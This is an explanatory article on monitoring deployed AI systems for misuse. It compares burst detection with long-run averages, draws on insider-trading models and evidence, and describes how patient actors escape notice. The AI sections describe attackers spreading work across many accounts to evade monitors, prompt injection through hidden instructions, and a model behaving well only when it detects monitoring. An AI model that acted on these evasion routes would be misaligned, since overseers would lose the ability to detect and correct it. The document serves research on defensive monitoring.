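# Bursts and averages as evidence of misuse in deployed AI systems

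## What does it mean to watch for bursts instead of averages?

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep records of how people use them and search those records for signs of harm. A customer may be writing malware or running a scam. The model may also do something nobody asked for, especially when it works as an agent, a program in which a language model runs in a loop, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the results before its next step. Companies can look for bursts, which are sudden, short changes, such as an account jumping from a few requests a day to hundreds in an hour. They can also check whether totals and averages have changed, either over weeks or over all users together.

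There is no settled practice for this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists questions the participants could not agree on or answer, including whether events or a fixed schedule should determine how often to monitor, and how to take a long-term view instead of going from incident to incident.

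### What a provider can record

According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects a consumer ChatGPT user's prompts and uploaded files, name and contact details, payment information and transaction history, IP address, device type, and the date and time of each request. When the model works as an agent, the user's record can also include its tool calls, such as a search it ran or an email it sent.

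Separate contracts, rather than this policy, cover what business customers send through the API, the interface their software uses to call the model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets approved customers with confidential data opt out of human review of their prompts, but warns that this may make its abuse detection less accurate.

Usage can be measured even when no person reads the text. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets organisations look up their own use of the company's Claude models. It counts tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and uses of tools such as web search. It can break token counts down by model, by workspace and by API key, the password-like code that identifies a customer's software. The counts cover intervals of one minute, one hour or one day, and usually appear within five minutes of the request.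 Anthropic offers these figures for budgeting and performance tracking, so they don't show what its misuse team looks at, but they do show how detailed a record of volume alone can be.

The *unit of monitoring* is whatever a suspicion score is assigned to. The smallest unit is a single message. Anthropic acts at this level by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply when a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. It also investigates patterns of violations and acts against whole accounts.

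An account can be too coarse a unit, since one business account may have thousands of people behind it. OpenAI therefore asks business customers to attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, or a session code for visitors who have not logged in. An account can also be too fine a unit when an attack is spread across several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who opens as many accounts as the job needs and gives each a piece of work that looks harmless alone. The useful unit is then the group of linked accounts. The largest unit is the whole population of users. Anthropic built a tool for that level, and reports in *Clio* (2024) that it helped detect coordinated misuse that was invisible in any individual conversation.

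### Bursts, averages and windows

A *burst* is a departure from an actor's or a system's usual activity that lasts much less time than the period being monitored. For example, an account that normally sends nothing at night produces a burst if it sends 300 requests between two and three one morning. A *steady-state statistic*, or "average" for short, is a total, mean or rate over a long period or a whole population, such as the share of all requests last month that a classifier marked as related to hacking.

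Watching for bursts and watching averages both require a baseline of usual activity. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, a short guide to this kind of analysis, warns that baselines may fail to capture the legitimate variety in how people use a service. For example, an accountant might use a service heavily for one month of the year and very little for the other eleven without misusing it.

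The *window* is the stretch of time over which a monitor adds up evidence before deciding whether to raise an alarm. A monitor that counts an account's requests over the past ten minutes has a ten-minute window. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the choice of window to industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart's rule raised an alarm the first time a reading fell outside fixed limits, and ignored every earlier reading. The rule was easy to run but very slow to catch small changes. E. S. Page later proposed adding up past readings, so that many slightly odd ones could together trigger an alarm that none would trigger alone.

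### Three choices in one phrase

Choosing between bursts and averages involves three decisions that a monitoring team can make separately: whether the time window is short or long, whether to track a single actor or everyone, and whether to measure volume (the number of requests or tokens, or their cost) or content (what the messages ask for and what the model does). People tend to associate bursts with one account's volume over a few minutes and averages with the whole service over a month, but other combinations are possible.

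Suppose a small web-design firm sends 200 requests every working day, or 4,400 in a 30-day period with 22 working days. A classifier marks about one request in 200 as related to hacking, usually because somebody has asked why a login page is insecure. One night, between 2 and 3 a.m., an employee uses the firm's account to break into another company's server. The break-in takes 300 requests, and the classifier marks 60 of them, since the rest look like ordinary programming. Across all accounts, the provider handles a million requests a minute, and the classifier also marks about one in 200 of those.

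| Window and unit | Volume | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, this account | 300 requests; usually none | 60 marked; usually none |
| Thirty days, this account | 4,700 requests; usually 4,400 | 1.7% marked; usually 0.5% |
| One hour, all users | 300 extra in 60 million | 60 extra in 300,000 marked |
| Thirty days, all users | 300 extra in 43 billion | 60 extra in 216 million marked |

The break-in is obvious in the one-hour view of the account. Over thirty days, the account's volume rises by only 7%, which one moderately busy week could also produce, so anyone watching the monthly total would miss it. But the account's monthly *content* figure more than triples, so a long average can reveal a burst if it measures the right thing. Averaging across all users, instead of looking at the single account, hides the break-in completely, whatever the window or measure.

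Small changes to the example affect what a monitor can detect. Suppose the firm had spent that hour translating 300 product descriptions. The volume column would look the same and the content column would show nothing, so a monitor that counted only requests would raise a false alarm. If the employee instead spread the 300 requests over the month's working days, about 14 a day, the burst would disappear but the thirty-day figures would not change. If the employee opened 100 accounts and sent three requests from each, no single account would show much over any time window, and the provider would have to link the accounts before it could see the pattern.

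Real systems also mix these choices, and neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's is clearly a burst detector or an average. Microsoft runs classifiers over prompts and replies, then uses the results in a separate score for each customer's pattern of use. That score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the conduct looks deliberate (for example, repeated attempts to bypass the model's safety rules) and how the pattern is changing. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a rule for its GPT-5 models that sorts requests into risk levels by content. OpenAI sends an error and a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels, and cuts off its access if the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days.

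Some harm exists only in the aggregate, even within one customer's use. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be a developer testing a page or a click farm, which fakes clicks on advertisements for money, and no single request is enough to tell which. Their method at Anthropic has a model summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then has a model read hundreds of those summaries together, typically from one user, and report on the overall pattern to human reviewers. In terms of the three choices, this method monitors one actor's content over many interactions, and it can detect misuse without a spike in any measure.

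### False alarms and late alarms

The base rate and the false-alarm rate help describe how well either approach works. The *base rate* is the share of accounts, sessions or days that involve misuse. If 100 of a service's million accounts are misused this month, the base rate is one in 10,000. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags. In this example, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, making the 100 misused ones hard to find among them.

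Both numbers are hard to get in practice. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Dividing one of these figures by another doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which requires the number of innocent accounts. Not everyone who is wrongly banned appeals, and some bans have nothing to do with harmful use, since Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries it does not serve. Designers of laboratory tests know exactly which cases are harmful, but harmful cases are far more common in their tests than in real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids measures that depend on how common harm is in the test set, and reports how much harm a monitor catches while flagging fewer than one innocent case in ten.

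*Detection delay* is the time between the start of harmful activity and the alarm. If the web-design firm's employee starts at 2:00 and the alert goes off at 2:25, the delay is 25 minutes. The delay depends on how many readings the monitor needs and how often it takes them. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) works through a case with a delay of 60 readings, which is two months at one reading a day or one second at 60 readings a second. A more sensitive setting would have shortened the delay but caused a false alarm, a trade-off that recurs throughout the subject.

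How much harm a late alarm allows depends on what the agent does in the meantime. In one test case built by Pramod and colleagues, an agent steals passwords. It drafts a fake email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data out at message 68. An alarm at message 25 can still stop the theft, but by message 71 the data can't be recalled and an alarm only helps document what happened. An alarm at message 1 also earns no credit in their scoring, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong and the interruption would be arbitrary.

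### Misuse and misbehaviour

*Misuse* is harm a person causes with the model, and *misbehaviour* is harm the model causes without the user asking for it. Prompt injection falls between the two, and the account holder is a victim of it. An outsider hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads the text follows the instruction as though its user had given it.

Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor should judge what the agent does, wherever the harmful idea came from. This seems right for stopping an action in progress. But identifying a burst requires a baseline, and the source of the harmful idea determines whose usual activity that baseline should be. When a customer misuses a model, it is sensible to compare the activity with the account's own history and to close the account. When the model misbehaves, the customer's history is a poor guide, and it is better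 to compare the activity with how the same model usually acts on similar tasks. Closing the account in that case leaves the same model running in every other account.

A record with no unusual activity is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks, because misusers and models may both avoid standing out. The Alan Turing Institute notes that skilled attackers can disguise their activity as normal traffic. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed raises a similar worry, that a model could behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it does not.

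### The comparison with trading

People who monitor stock markets have faced a similar problem for much longer. They see orders from many traders, a few of whom have private information. The orders don't show which traders those are, so observers have to infer from the whole stream whether any informed traders are present.

The sequence of buy and sell orders reaching a market is called *order flow*. An *informed trader* trades on valuable information that others in the market lack, such as an employee who buys shares in a company days before it announces a takeover. Informed trading need not be illegal; an analyst who has done better research is informed too. A *noise trader* trades for reasons unrelated to private information, like a retired couple who sell shares to pay for a new roof.

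Another term that comes up constantly is the *bid-ask spread*, the difference between the bid and the ask. The SEC's *Bid Price/Ask Price*, a glossary entry from the US market regulator, defines the bid as the highest price a buyer will pay at a given time and the ask as the lowest price at which a seller will sell. If the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.04, the spread is four cents. Dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at posted prices lose money to people who know more than they do. A wider spread gives them some protection, so researchers often treat a wide spread as a sign of informed trading.

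When the finance model is applied to AI, requests replace orders, ordinary customers replace noise traders, and the few people misusing the model replace informed traders. The comparison is appealing partly because finance has had more practice. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that finance has refined threat models for finding indicators of harm, while other sectors are still working towards them. That is one unnamed person's opinion, but finance researchers can check whether a measure works by testing it on trades that were in fact based on inside information, and AI monitoring mostly lacks comparable data.

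Still, the comparison is a hypothesis to be tested. An informed trader has to act before the news comes out, while a scammer can often wait. An AI provider can often read the messages, while someone watching order flow sees only prices, quantities and times. The hypothesis also depends on the claim that people trading on inside information briefly disturb the order flow in a way an outsider can notice.

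## Why would an informed trader show up in order flow?

Two 1985 papers explain how dealers can learn about private information from the orders they receive. One takes the timing of orders as given, while in the other, the informed trader chooses it. This difference strongly affects whether an outsider should expect to see a burst.

### One-sided orders as evidence

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) describes a dealer who posts a bid and an ask. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys one unit, sells one unit or leaves. Some are informed and the rest are noise traders, but the dealer can't tell which are which. Competition from other dealers keeps the dealer's average profit at zero.

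Suppose the share is worth either $100 or $110, with equal probability, and one customer in five knows which. The other four buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $110, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, because every informed customer buys and so do half of the others. If it is worth $100, only uninformed customers buy, and the probability is 0.4. A purchase is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the share is worth $110 as if it is worth $100. By Bayes' rule, one purchase moves the odds that it is worth $110 from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 0.6. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by 1.5, so three in a row bring them to about 3.4:1, a probability of 0.77.

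The dealer therefore sets the ask at $106, the share's average value if the next customer buys, and the bid at $104, its average value if the next customer sells. The dealer in this model has no costs, so the whole $2 spread comes from the risk of trading with someone better informed. If one customer in ten were informed, the spread would be $1.

The calculation depends only on the excess of purchases over sales, not on how fast the orders arrive. Three purchases in a minute and three in a week both give a probability of 0.77, and three later sales would bring it back to 0.5. Glosten and Milgrom mention that private news might cause insiders' orders to bunch together, but they don't try to explain when that would happen. Their model supports watching one-sided totals, because a burst matters in it only if the burst is lopsided.

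The evidence also builds up slowly. When one customer in five is informed, the dealer needs to see twelve more purchases than sales to be 99% sure of the high value, which takes 60 trades on average. When one in ten is informed, reaching the same certainty takes about 230 trades, so halving the proportion of informed customers roughly quadruples the wait. The 0.77 is the probability that the share has the high value. After three purchases in a row, the probability that a particular one of those buyers was informed has risen only from 20% to 26%.

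Averaging the spread over a long period can also make a market with fewer informed customers look like one with more. A larger share of informed customers widens the spread at first, but the dealer also learns the true value sooner, and the spread then closes. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that, over a period long enough for nearly all the information to come out, the average spread with one informed customer in ten would be about twice the average with one in five.

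### An insider who chooses how much to trade

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, lets the informed trader choose how much to trade. A single insider knows the share's eventual value v. Everyone else knows only that v follows a normal distribution around the current price p0, with standard deviation σv. Noise traders place a random net order u, with mean zero and standard deviation σu, and the insider chooses an order x without seeing u. Dealers then see only the sum x + u and set the price at the share's expected value given that sum.

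Suppose dealers raise the price by λ for every share of net buying, so that p = p0 + λ(x + u). The insider then expects a profit of (v − p0 − λx)x. A bigger order earns the insider's margin on more shares but also raises the price of all of them, and the best compromise is x = (v − p0)/(2λ). Writing β for 1/(2λ), the insider's order is β(v − p0). The dealers, meanwhile, need the λ that best predicts v from the total order, which is βσv²/(β²σv² + σu²). Both conditions hold only when

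β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu).

If σv = $2 and σu = 1,000 shares, then β is 500 shares per dollar of mispricing and λ is $0.001 per share. An insider who knows the share is worth $3 more than its price buys 1,500 shares. This raises the price by $1.50 on average, so the insider expects to make $2,250.

Over many such situations, the insider's orders have a standard deviation of β × σv = 1,000 shares, the same as the noise. The two standard deviations are equal for any values of σv and σu. Kyle calls the noise "camouflage". If noise trading doubles, the insider's orders double too, λ halves, and prices reveal as much as before.

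When there is only one round of trading, noise traders don't hide the insider completely, because adding the insider's orders to theirs raises the standard deviation of the total from 1,000 shares to 1,414. An imbalance of more than 2,000 shares occurs in about 5% of rounds with noise traders alone and about 16% with the insider present. A large imbalance is therefore some evidence of an insider, though noise traders produce many of them too.

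### Why a patient insider leaves no burst

With many rounds of trading, a purchase now raises the price of every later purchase, so the insider has a reason to go slowly. Kyle works out what happens when the rounds become so frequent that trading is continuous. The insider trades a little at a time, and the price approaches v at a steady rate and reaches it at the close. In the example above, the insider's average profit over all the values the share might have is $2,000, compared with $1,000 from a single round.

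If the share is again worth $3 more than its price, the insider expects to buy 1,500 shares at an even pace over the day. In four minutes, about a hundredth of a US trading day, the insider's expected purchases are 15 shares, while the noise orders have a standard deviation of 100. Over a tenth of the day the two figures are 150 and 316, and over the whole day they are 1,500 and 1,000. The insider stands out more in longer windows because noise orders partly cancel each other, while the insider's orders mostly point the same way. Kyle similarly observes that the insider's trading volume is in a sense small, but it determines the final price because the trades are positively correlated from one period to the next.

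This helps only someone who already knows which way the news pointed, such as an investigator looking back after the announcement. Someone watching live has much less to go on. Kyle shows that, to dealers, the price looks like a random walk with no drift and constant volatility. Each price change is the order flow multiplied by a constant, so the order flow must look like that too, with the same volatility as noise trading alone. The day's total has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares whether or not there is an insider. The insider's trading no longer adds to the volatility, as it did in the single round, because the insider buys less after noise traders have pushed the price up and more after they have pushed it down.

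Back (1992), in *Insider Trading in Continuous Time*, extended the analysis to share values that aren't normally distributed and found that the insider still never places an order in a single lump. Dealers would easily spot a sudden jump in the order flow, so a patient insider has good reason to avoid one.

All of this assumes that dealers see only the total. The textbook *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) describes what changes if the insider must disclose each trade before the next round, roughly as US law requires of company managers and large shareholders. If the insider's first trade were based only on their information, disclosing it would reveal v completely. In the solution found by Huddart, Hughes and Levine, the insider therefore adds a random amount to every order except the last, with the same variance as the part based on information. Half of the variation in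 those orders is therefore noise. Disclosure still makes prices more accurate, but seeing exactly who traded what does not fully expose a careful insider.

### Rivals and short notice

The lone insider can trade patiently because nobody else knows the secret. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) considers several insiders who all know the same thing. If one of them waits, a rival can trade first at a better price, so they all trade aggressively and reveal most of their information very quickly. As the time between trading rounds approaches zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

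A version of Kyle's single round with several insiders shows how this affects the order flow. For the same $3 gap, one insider would buy 1,500 shares, while four would buy 750 each, or 3,000 together, which is far more than the noise can hide.

| Who is trading | Standard deviation of total order flow | Chance of an imbalance above 2,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Noise traders only | 1,000 | 5% |
| With one insider, single round | 1,414 | 16% |
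| With four insiders, single round | 2,236 | 37% |
| With one insider, trading all day | 1,000 | 5% |

Competition produces this rush only when the rivals know much the same thing. Vives describes work by Foster and Viswanathan in which each insider has a different, imperfect signal of the share's value. An insider who trades hard then reveals more to the other insiders than to the dealers, because the other insiders can combine what they learn with their own signals. Each insider therefore holds back in the hope that a rival will reveal something first, which Vives calls a waiting game. So whether a burst occurs depends on how much the insiders' information overlaps as well as on how many insiders there are.

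A deadline can also produce a burst if the insider learns the news shortly before it. In Kyle's continuous model, the insider responds more and more strongly to each dollar of remaining mispricing as the close approaches, but fewer dollars remain, so the expected pace of buying stays the same. That pace depends on how much time the insider had to begin with. Someone who learns of the $3 gap only four minutes before the close would buy about 150 shares in that time, ten times as many as an insider who had known all day would buy in the same four minutes. If dealers know that the news is so close, they also make the price ten times as sensitive to each order, which would raise the illiquidity measures too.

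Other reasons for impatience have a similar effect. Vives points to a model by Chau and Vayanos in which an insider receives new information every period and trades on it quickly because it may leak or go out of date.

### Waiting for a busy market

In Kyle's model, noise traders are equally active all day, but real investors are not. In *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2016) let the amount of noise trading rise and fall at random, and assume that both the insider and the dealers can see its current level.

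In the simplest case, nobody can predict whether noise trading will go up or down next. If noise trading doubles in the continuous example, the insider buys 3,000 shares a day instead of 1,500, and the price impact of each share falls from $0.002 to $0.001. These changes cancel out, so the price behaves just as in Kyle's model.

If noise trading tends to return to its usual level, the insider has more to gain from timing trades. In a lull, the insider trades less than if the lull were permanent, because a better opportunity will probably come later. Dealers expect this and set prices accordingly, but the insider still trades most when the market is busy. Price impact is lowest at those times, so high price impact is a poor warning sign of the insider's heaviest trading.

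This also complicates burst detection. The insider's trading comes in bursts here, but at the same time as everyone else's. A monitor with access to the insider's account might detect the change. One limited to total volume would mostly detect busy days, and would have to compare the flow with what is normal for a day that busy.

The insider can wait safely only if they know the news won't come out in the meantime. Collin-Dufresne and Fos also consider the case where the announcement could come at any moment. If it takes ten days on average and noise trading shows no trend, half of the private information reaches the price within about three and a half days. The insider still prefers to trade in a busy market but can't risk waiting long for one.

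### The probability of informed trading

These models describe what an insider would do, but they don't directly measure how much informed trading a particular share attracts. In 1996, David Easley, Nicholas Kiefer, Maureen O'Hara and Joseph Paperman proposed a way to estimate it, using what Lerner (2014) describes as a version of the Glosten–Milgrom model. Their estimate is called the *probability of informed trading*, or PIN.

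Their model treats each day as a separate draw. With probability α, private news exists that day. Informed traders then place μ orders on average, all of them purchases if the news is good and all of them sales if it is bad. Uninformed traders place an average of εb purchases and εs sales every day, news or no news. Averaged over all days, there are αμ informed orders and αμ + εb + εs orders altogether, so the share of orders that come from informed traders is

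PIN = αμ / (αμ + εb + εs).

With α = 0.3, μ = 100 and both values of ε at 150, this is 30/330, or about 9%.

Researchers can't observe these four numbers, so they infer them from daily counts of purchases and sales. In this example, an ordinary day brings about 150 of each, a day with good news brings about 250 purchases and 150 sales, and a day with bad news brings about 150 purchases and 250 sales. For any proposed set of values, a researcher can calculate how likely a day's counts would be on each of these three kinds of day, then take the average, weighted by how often each kind should occur. Multiplying these averages across all the days gives the likelihood of the full record, and the best estimate is the set of values that makes it highest. This typically takes months of data, because a handful of days is too few to estimate how often news arrives.

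PIN is therefore a steady-state statistic that summarizes short bursts of informed trading. On a news day in the example, informed traders place 100 of the 400 orders, or 25%. Purchases exceed sales by about 100, while on an ordinary day the difference is usually within 35 either way. This makes a news day easy to spot, but PIN is 9% because it also averages in the seven days out of ten without news.

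The averaging also hides how concentrated the informed trading is. If news came on only 3% of days but attracted 1,000 informed orders each time, PIN would again be about 9%. A share with rare, intense bursts of informed trading gets the same score as one with frequent, mild activity, even though their estimates of α and μ are very different.

The model also assumes that uninformed traders are equally active every day. An insider who waits for a busy market breaks that assumption, because the insider's orders then arrive with many uninformed ones. Other researchers have questioned whether PIN, or a later version based on trading volume, measures informed trading at all.

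### A prediction that data can test

Together, the models predict that a burst is a sign of haste or competition, rather than of information alone. An insider who has months to trade and no rivals should leave little trace in any short window, and may even trade when the usual warning signs are weakest. If the same insider has only two days, or three colleagues learn the same secret, one-sided orders should pile up.

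Uninformed traders can be in a hurry too. A fund that has to raise cash by the close will trade quickly and in one direction. The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model would lower the price after the fund's sales just as readily as after an insider's.

The prediction would fail if the usual measures caught patient and hurried insiders equally well, or missed both. Testing it on known insider trades requires a record of how long each trader had to act. *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (Ahern, 2018) uses such a record, drawn from US prosecutions and regulatory cases over illegal insider trading.

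## Do trading measures detect people known to have had inside information?

Ahern used all the insider trading cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed between 2009 and 2013 to collect the dates on which people learned inside information and traded on it. The sample has 410 events at 312 companies. Each event is a piece of news that somebody traded on before its release. Mergers and takeovers make up 52% of the events and earnings announcements 28%.

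For each event, Ahern looked at the trading days from 120 days to two days before the announcement, about 48,000 days in all. Insiders traded on 4.6% of them, or between five and six days per event. The test is whether the usual measures of informed trading look different on those days. Each measure gives one number per day:

- The *quoted spread* is the bid-ask spread as a percentage of the price, averaged over the day.
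- The *effective spread* is twice the distance between a trade's actual price and the midpoint of the bid and the ask, since many trades happen between the two quotes.
- *Price impact* is based on how far that midpoint moves in the five minutes after a trade.
- *Kyle's lambda* is the price change that goes with a given amount of net buying, an estimate of λ in Kyle's model.
- *Amihud illiquidity* is the size of the day's price change divided by the dollar value of the day's trading.
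- *Absolute order imbalance* is the difference between the number of purchases and sales, as a share of all trades. A day with 600 purchases and 400 sales has an imbalance of 20%, and so does a day with 400 purchases and 600 sales.

All of these except order imbalance are *illiquidity measures*, which estimate how costly it is to trade. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so a trade counts here as a "purchase" if the buyer initiated it by accepting the ask, and as a "sale" if the seller initiated it by accepting the bid. Researchers have to infer which it was from the price.

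Ahern compares each day with other days for the same company (an *event fixed effect*), because differences between companies could mislead. Technology companies, for example, might have both wide spreads and a lot of leaks. A second adjustment, the *event-day fixed effect*, removes whatever is typical a given number of days from an announcement. With both adjustments, a wide spread three days before a takeover counts only if it is wide for that company and wide compared with other companies' spreads three days before their own news. Ahern also controls for the day's trading volume and price change.

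### Flat measures during heavy insider trading

Insider trading became much more common as the news approached. Insiders were trading in about 5% of events forty days before good news and in about 30% in the last few days. Over those forty days, share prices rose by roughly 8% before good news and fell by about 2.5% before bad news. Trading volume also rose, but spreads, Kyle's lambda and order imbalance stayed flat or fell slightly.

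In regressions with both fixed effects, Ahern also found no measure that was clearly related to whether insiders were trading that day. The realized spread, a variant of the effective spread, came closest, but the relationship was weak. Without the event-day adjustment, Kyle's lambda was lower on insider days, when a useful warning sign would be higher.

Trading volume was a better indicator of insider trading. On Ahern's estimates, a day with twice a company's usual volume was about half a percentage point more likely to include insider trading, against an average probability of 4.6%. This small difference may arise because insiders add to the volume or because they choose days when other people are already trading heavily.

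### Four days' notice or forty-three

Ahern suspected that the measures failed because insiders with plenty of time wait for days when trading is cheap, as the theory of patient insiders predicts. If so, the measures should work better on insiders who can't wait.

Ahern measured *urgency* in two ways. Daily urgency is one divided by the number of days left before the news, so it is 0.01 with a hundred days to go and 0.5 with two. Event urgency is one divided by the lead time, which is the number of days between the original leak and the announcement. It is a stricter test, because an insider with four days left may have learned the secret yesterday or weeks ago, and one who learned it weeks ago may already have bought on the best days. The median lead time was nine days. Lead times averaged 43 days for events above the median and four days for those below it.

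The results changed sharply once Ahern took urgency into account. When the news was far off, a quoted spread one standard deviation wider than usual was associated with a 0.6-point fall in the chance of insider trading. When daily urgency was one standard deviation higher, or about 16 days before the news, the same widening was associated with a 0.6-point rise. The difference of 1.2 points is 26% of the average chance. The difference was the same size for Kyle's lambda and 0.7 points for order imbalance. Under the stricter measure, the difference for the quoted spread shrank to 0.7 points, or 15% of the average, but remained statistically significant.

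These percentages are shares of days with a known insider trade, not detection rates. Adding the full 1.2 points to the 4.6% average gives 5.8%, so about 94 of every 100 days with that warning sign would still have no known insider trade. Every company in the sample had insiders trading in it at some point, so the base rate in the market as a whole must be far lower, and the share of false alarms higher.

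None of the measures reliably detected insiders who had a long time to act, a finding that also appears in the published version of the study. If a company's secret leaked six weeks early, insiders could buy its shares for weeks while its spread looked normal.

Fund managers and analysts at investment firms accounted for most of the link between Kyle's lambda and urgent insider trading. Trades by company executives showed no such link even when the executives had little time, perhaps because they tend to make small trades. Among traders with plenty of time, investment analysts and corporate managers were the most likely to choose days when trading was cheap, while low-level employees and small business owners traded regardless of cost.

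### Activists who pick their days

Another group of informed traders has to disclose its trades by law. In the US, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares and wants to influence its management must file a Schedule 13D, which lists the investor's trades over the previous 60 days. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) used these filings to study how the measures behave when activist investors buy.

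An activist's secret is their own plan, such as replacing the board, and that plan is usually worth money to other shareholders. In a 2012 working paper version, which covers 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010, the target's shares beat the market by about 6% between ten days before the filing and the day after it. The average activist bought on only about 15 of the 60 days, but accounted for around a quarter of all trading in the shares on those days. Buyers that large should be among the easiest for the measures to detect.

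The measures were lower when activists were buying, although informed trading should raise them. On days when activists bought, prices rose 0.62% more than the market, compared with a 0.04% lag on other days, so the buying seemed to push prices up. But Kyle's lambda averaged 12.35 on buying days and 16.85 on other days in the disclosure period. Price impact was also 19% lower, and spreads were narrower. PIN, a long-run statistic, did no better than the daily measures. It was more than 10% lower during the 60-day buying period than in the same weeks a year earlier.

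The first of Collin-Dufresne and Fos's two explanations is timing. Activists were more likely to buy when volume was high across the whole stock market, which a single activist is very unlikely to have caused. In 2012, the investor Carl Icahn's firm bought 7.5% of Chesapeake Energy on 18 trading days. Amihud illiquidity was 38% lower on those days than on the other days in the 60-day period.

The other explanation is that activists use *limit orders*, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. Suppose the bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.04. If an activist accepts the ask, the trade counts as a purchase. If the activist instead posts an offer to buy at $10.02, the spread falls from four cents to two. When somebody accepts that offer, the trade is below the new midpoint of $10.03, so the usual method classifies it as a sale. An activist buying on good news can therefore narrow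 the spread and move the order imbalance towards selling.

In Collin-Dufresne and Fos's working paper, a deadline and faster buying were not enough to make the measures work as warning signs. Under the rules of the time, activists who crossed the 5% threshold had to reveal themselves within ten days. After crossing it, they bought on 57% of trading days, up from 35%, and took 0.8% of the company on each buying day, up from 0.3%. Yet nearly all the measures still made the shares look cheaper to trade on buying days. Ten days may have been enough time to choose good moments to buy, or the activists may have kept using limit orders.

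### Insiders in stock and option markets

*Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) examines illegal insider trading in options as well as shares. A *call option* is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. It costs much less than the share, so an insider with good news and little money can make a larger bet than they could by buying shares. The study covers 5,058 trades in 615 companies, from 453 SEC cases, and about 30% of the trades were in options. On days when insiders traded, they accounted for more than 10% of the volume in the shares and more than 30% of the volume in the options.

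Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared each company's signals on insider days with the same company's signals 21 to 35 trading days earlier, after subtracting the change at similar-sized companies in the same industry. Six of the nine stock signals changed by a statistically significant amount, but only the price range, the gap between the day's highest and lowest quotes, moved in the direction theory predicts. The quoted spread, Amihud-style illiquidity and absolute order imbalance were all lower when insiders traded.

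Seven of the eight option signals moved, and more of them moved as expected. Option volume was unusually high, and so was *implied volatility*, the amount of future price movement that option prices imply. The ratio of option volume to stock volume was also a reliable sign of informed trading. The option signals may have moved partly because insiders make up such a large share of option trading. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a 2016 version of the study, with 370 cases, found that option measures also moved when insiders had bought only shares.

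The published article, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), reports that on insider days spreads were 10% narrower in stocks and 20% narrower in options, and volume and volatility were unusually high in both markets. The higher stock volume differs from the 2017 version, where the price range was the only stock signal that moved as predicted.

The 2017 version found stronger stock and option signals before unscheduled events, such as takeovers, than before scheduled ones, such as earnings reports. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta suggest that because everyone knows an earnings report is coming, many people without inside information also bet on the result, and their bets hide the insider's.

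The evidence conflicts on whether urgency matters. If spreads are narrow when insiders trade because insiders wait for liquid days, the pattern should weaken among people who got their tip late. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested this with tips that arrived within three trading days of the announcement and found the same negative relationship between illiquidity and informed trading. In the 2016 version of their paper, where the median insider traded three days after getting the tip, they doubted that strategic waiting explained the relationship. By 2019 they had concluded, from differences in how long the information lasted, that insiders do choose days with heavy uninformed trading.

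Ahern attributes the disagreement to research design, noting that Kacperczyk and Pagnotta did not use event-day fixed effects. This could matter a good deal, because if trading generally becomes cheaper in the weeks before an announcement, a comparison with days about a month earlier will make that change look like an effect of insider trading. Ahern's adjustment removes the part of the change that is common to all the events, but it requires a demanding statistical model. The urgency result comes from that model's interaction terms, not from a visible jump in the raw data.

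### Undetected insiders

Studies based on prosecutions include only the insiders that regulators found. If regulators look for wide spreads, their cases will tend to involve wide spreads whether or not insiders cause them.

For example, suppose insiders trade on 1,000 days, and spreads are wide on half of them, the same share as on other days. If regulators detect 20% of the insider days with wide spreads and 5% of those with narrow spreads, their cases will cover 100 days with wide spreads and 25 with narrow ones. A researcher who studied these cases would find wide spreads on 80% of insider days and might conclude that spreads reveal insiders, when the figure only reflects how regulators search.

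Ahern tested for this bias by separating the cases that market data probably brought to light from those with other origins. FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator, uses software to look for suspicious trading, so its involvement makes a market-data origin more likely, while the FBI's involvement makes it less likely. A large network of traders also makes it less likely, because investigators who catch one member can find the rest through phone records and interviews. Ahern then checked whether each measure's link with urgent insider trading differed between the groups.

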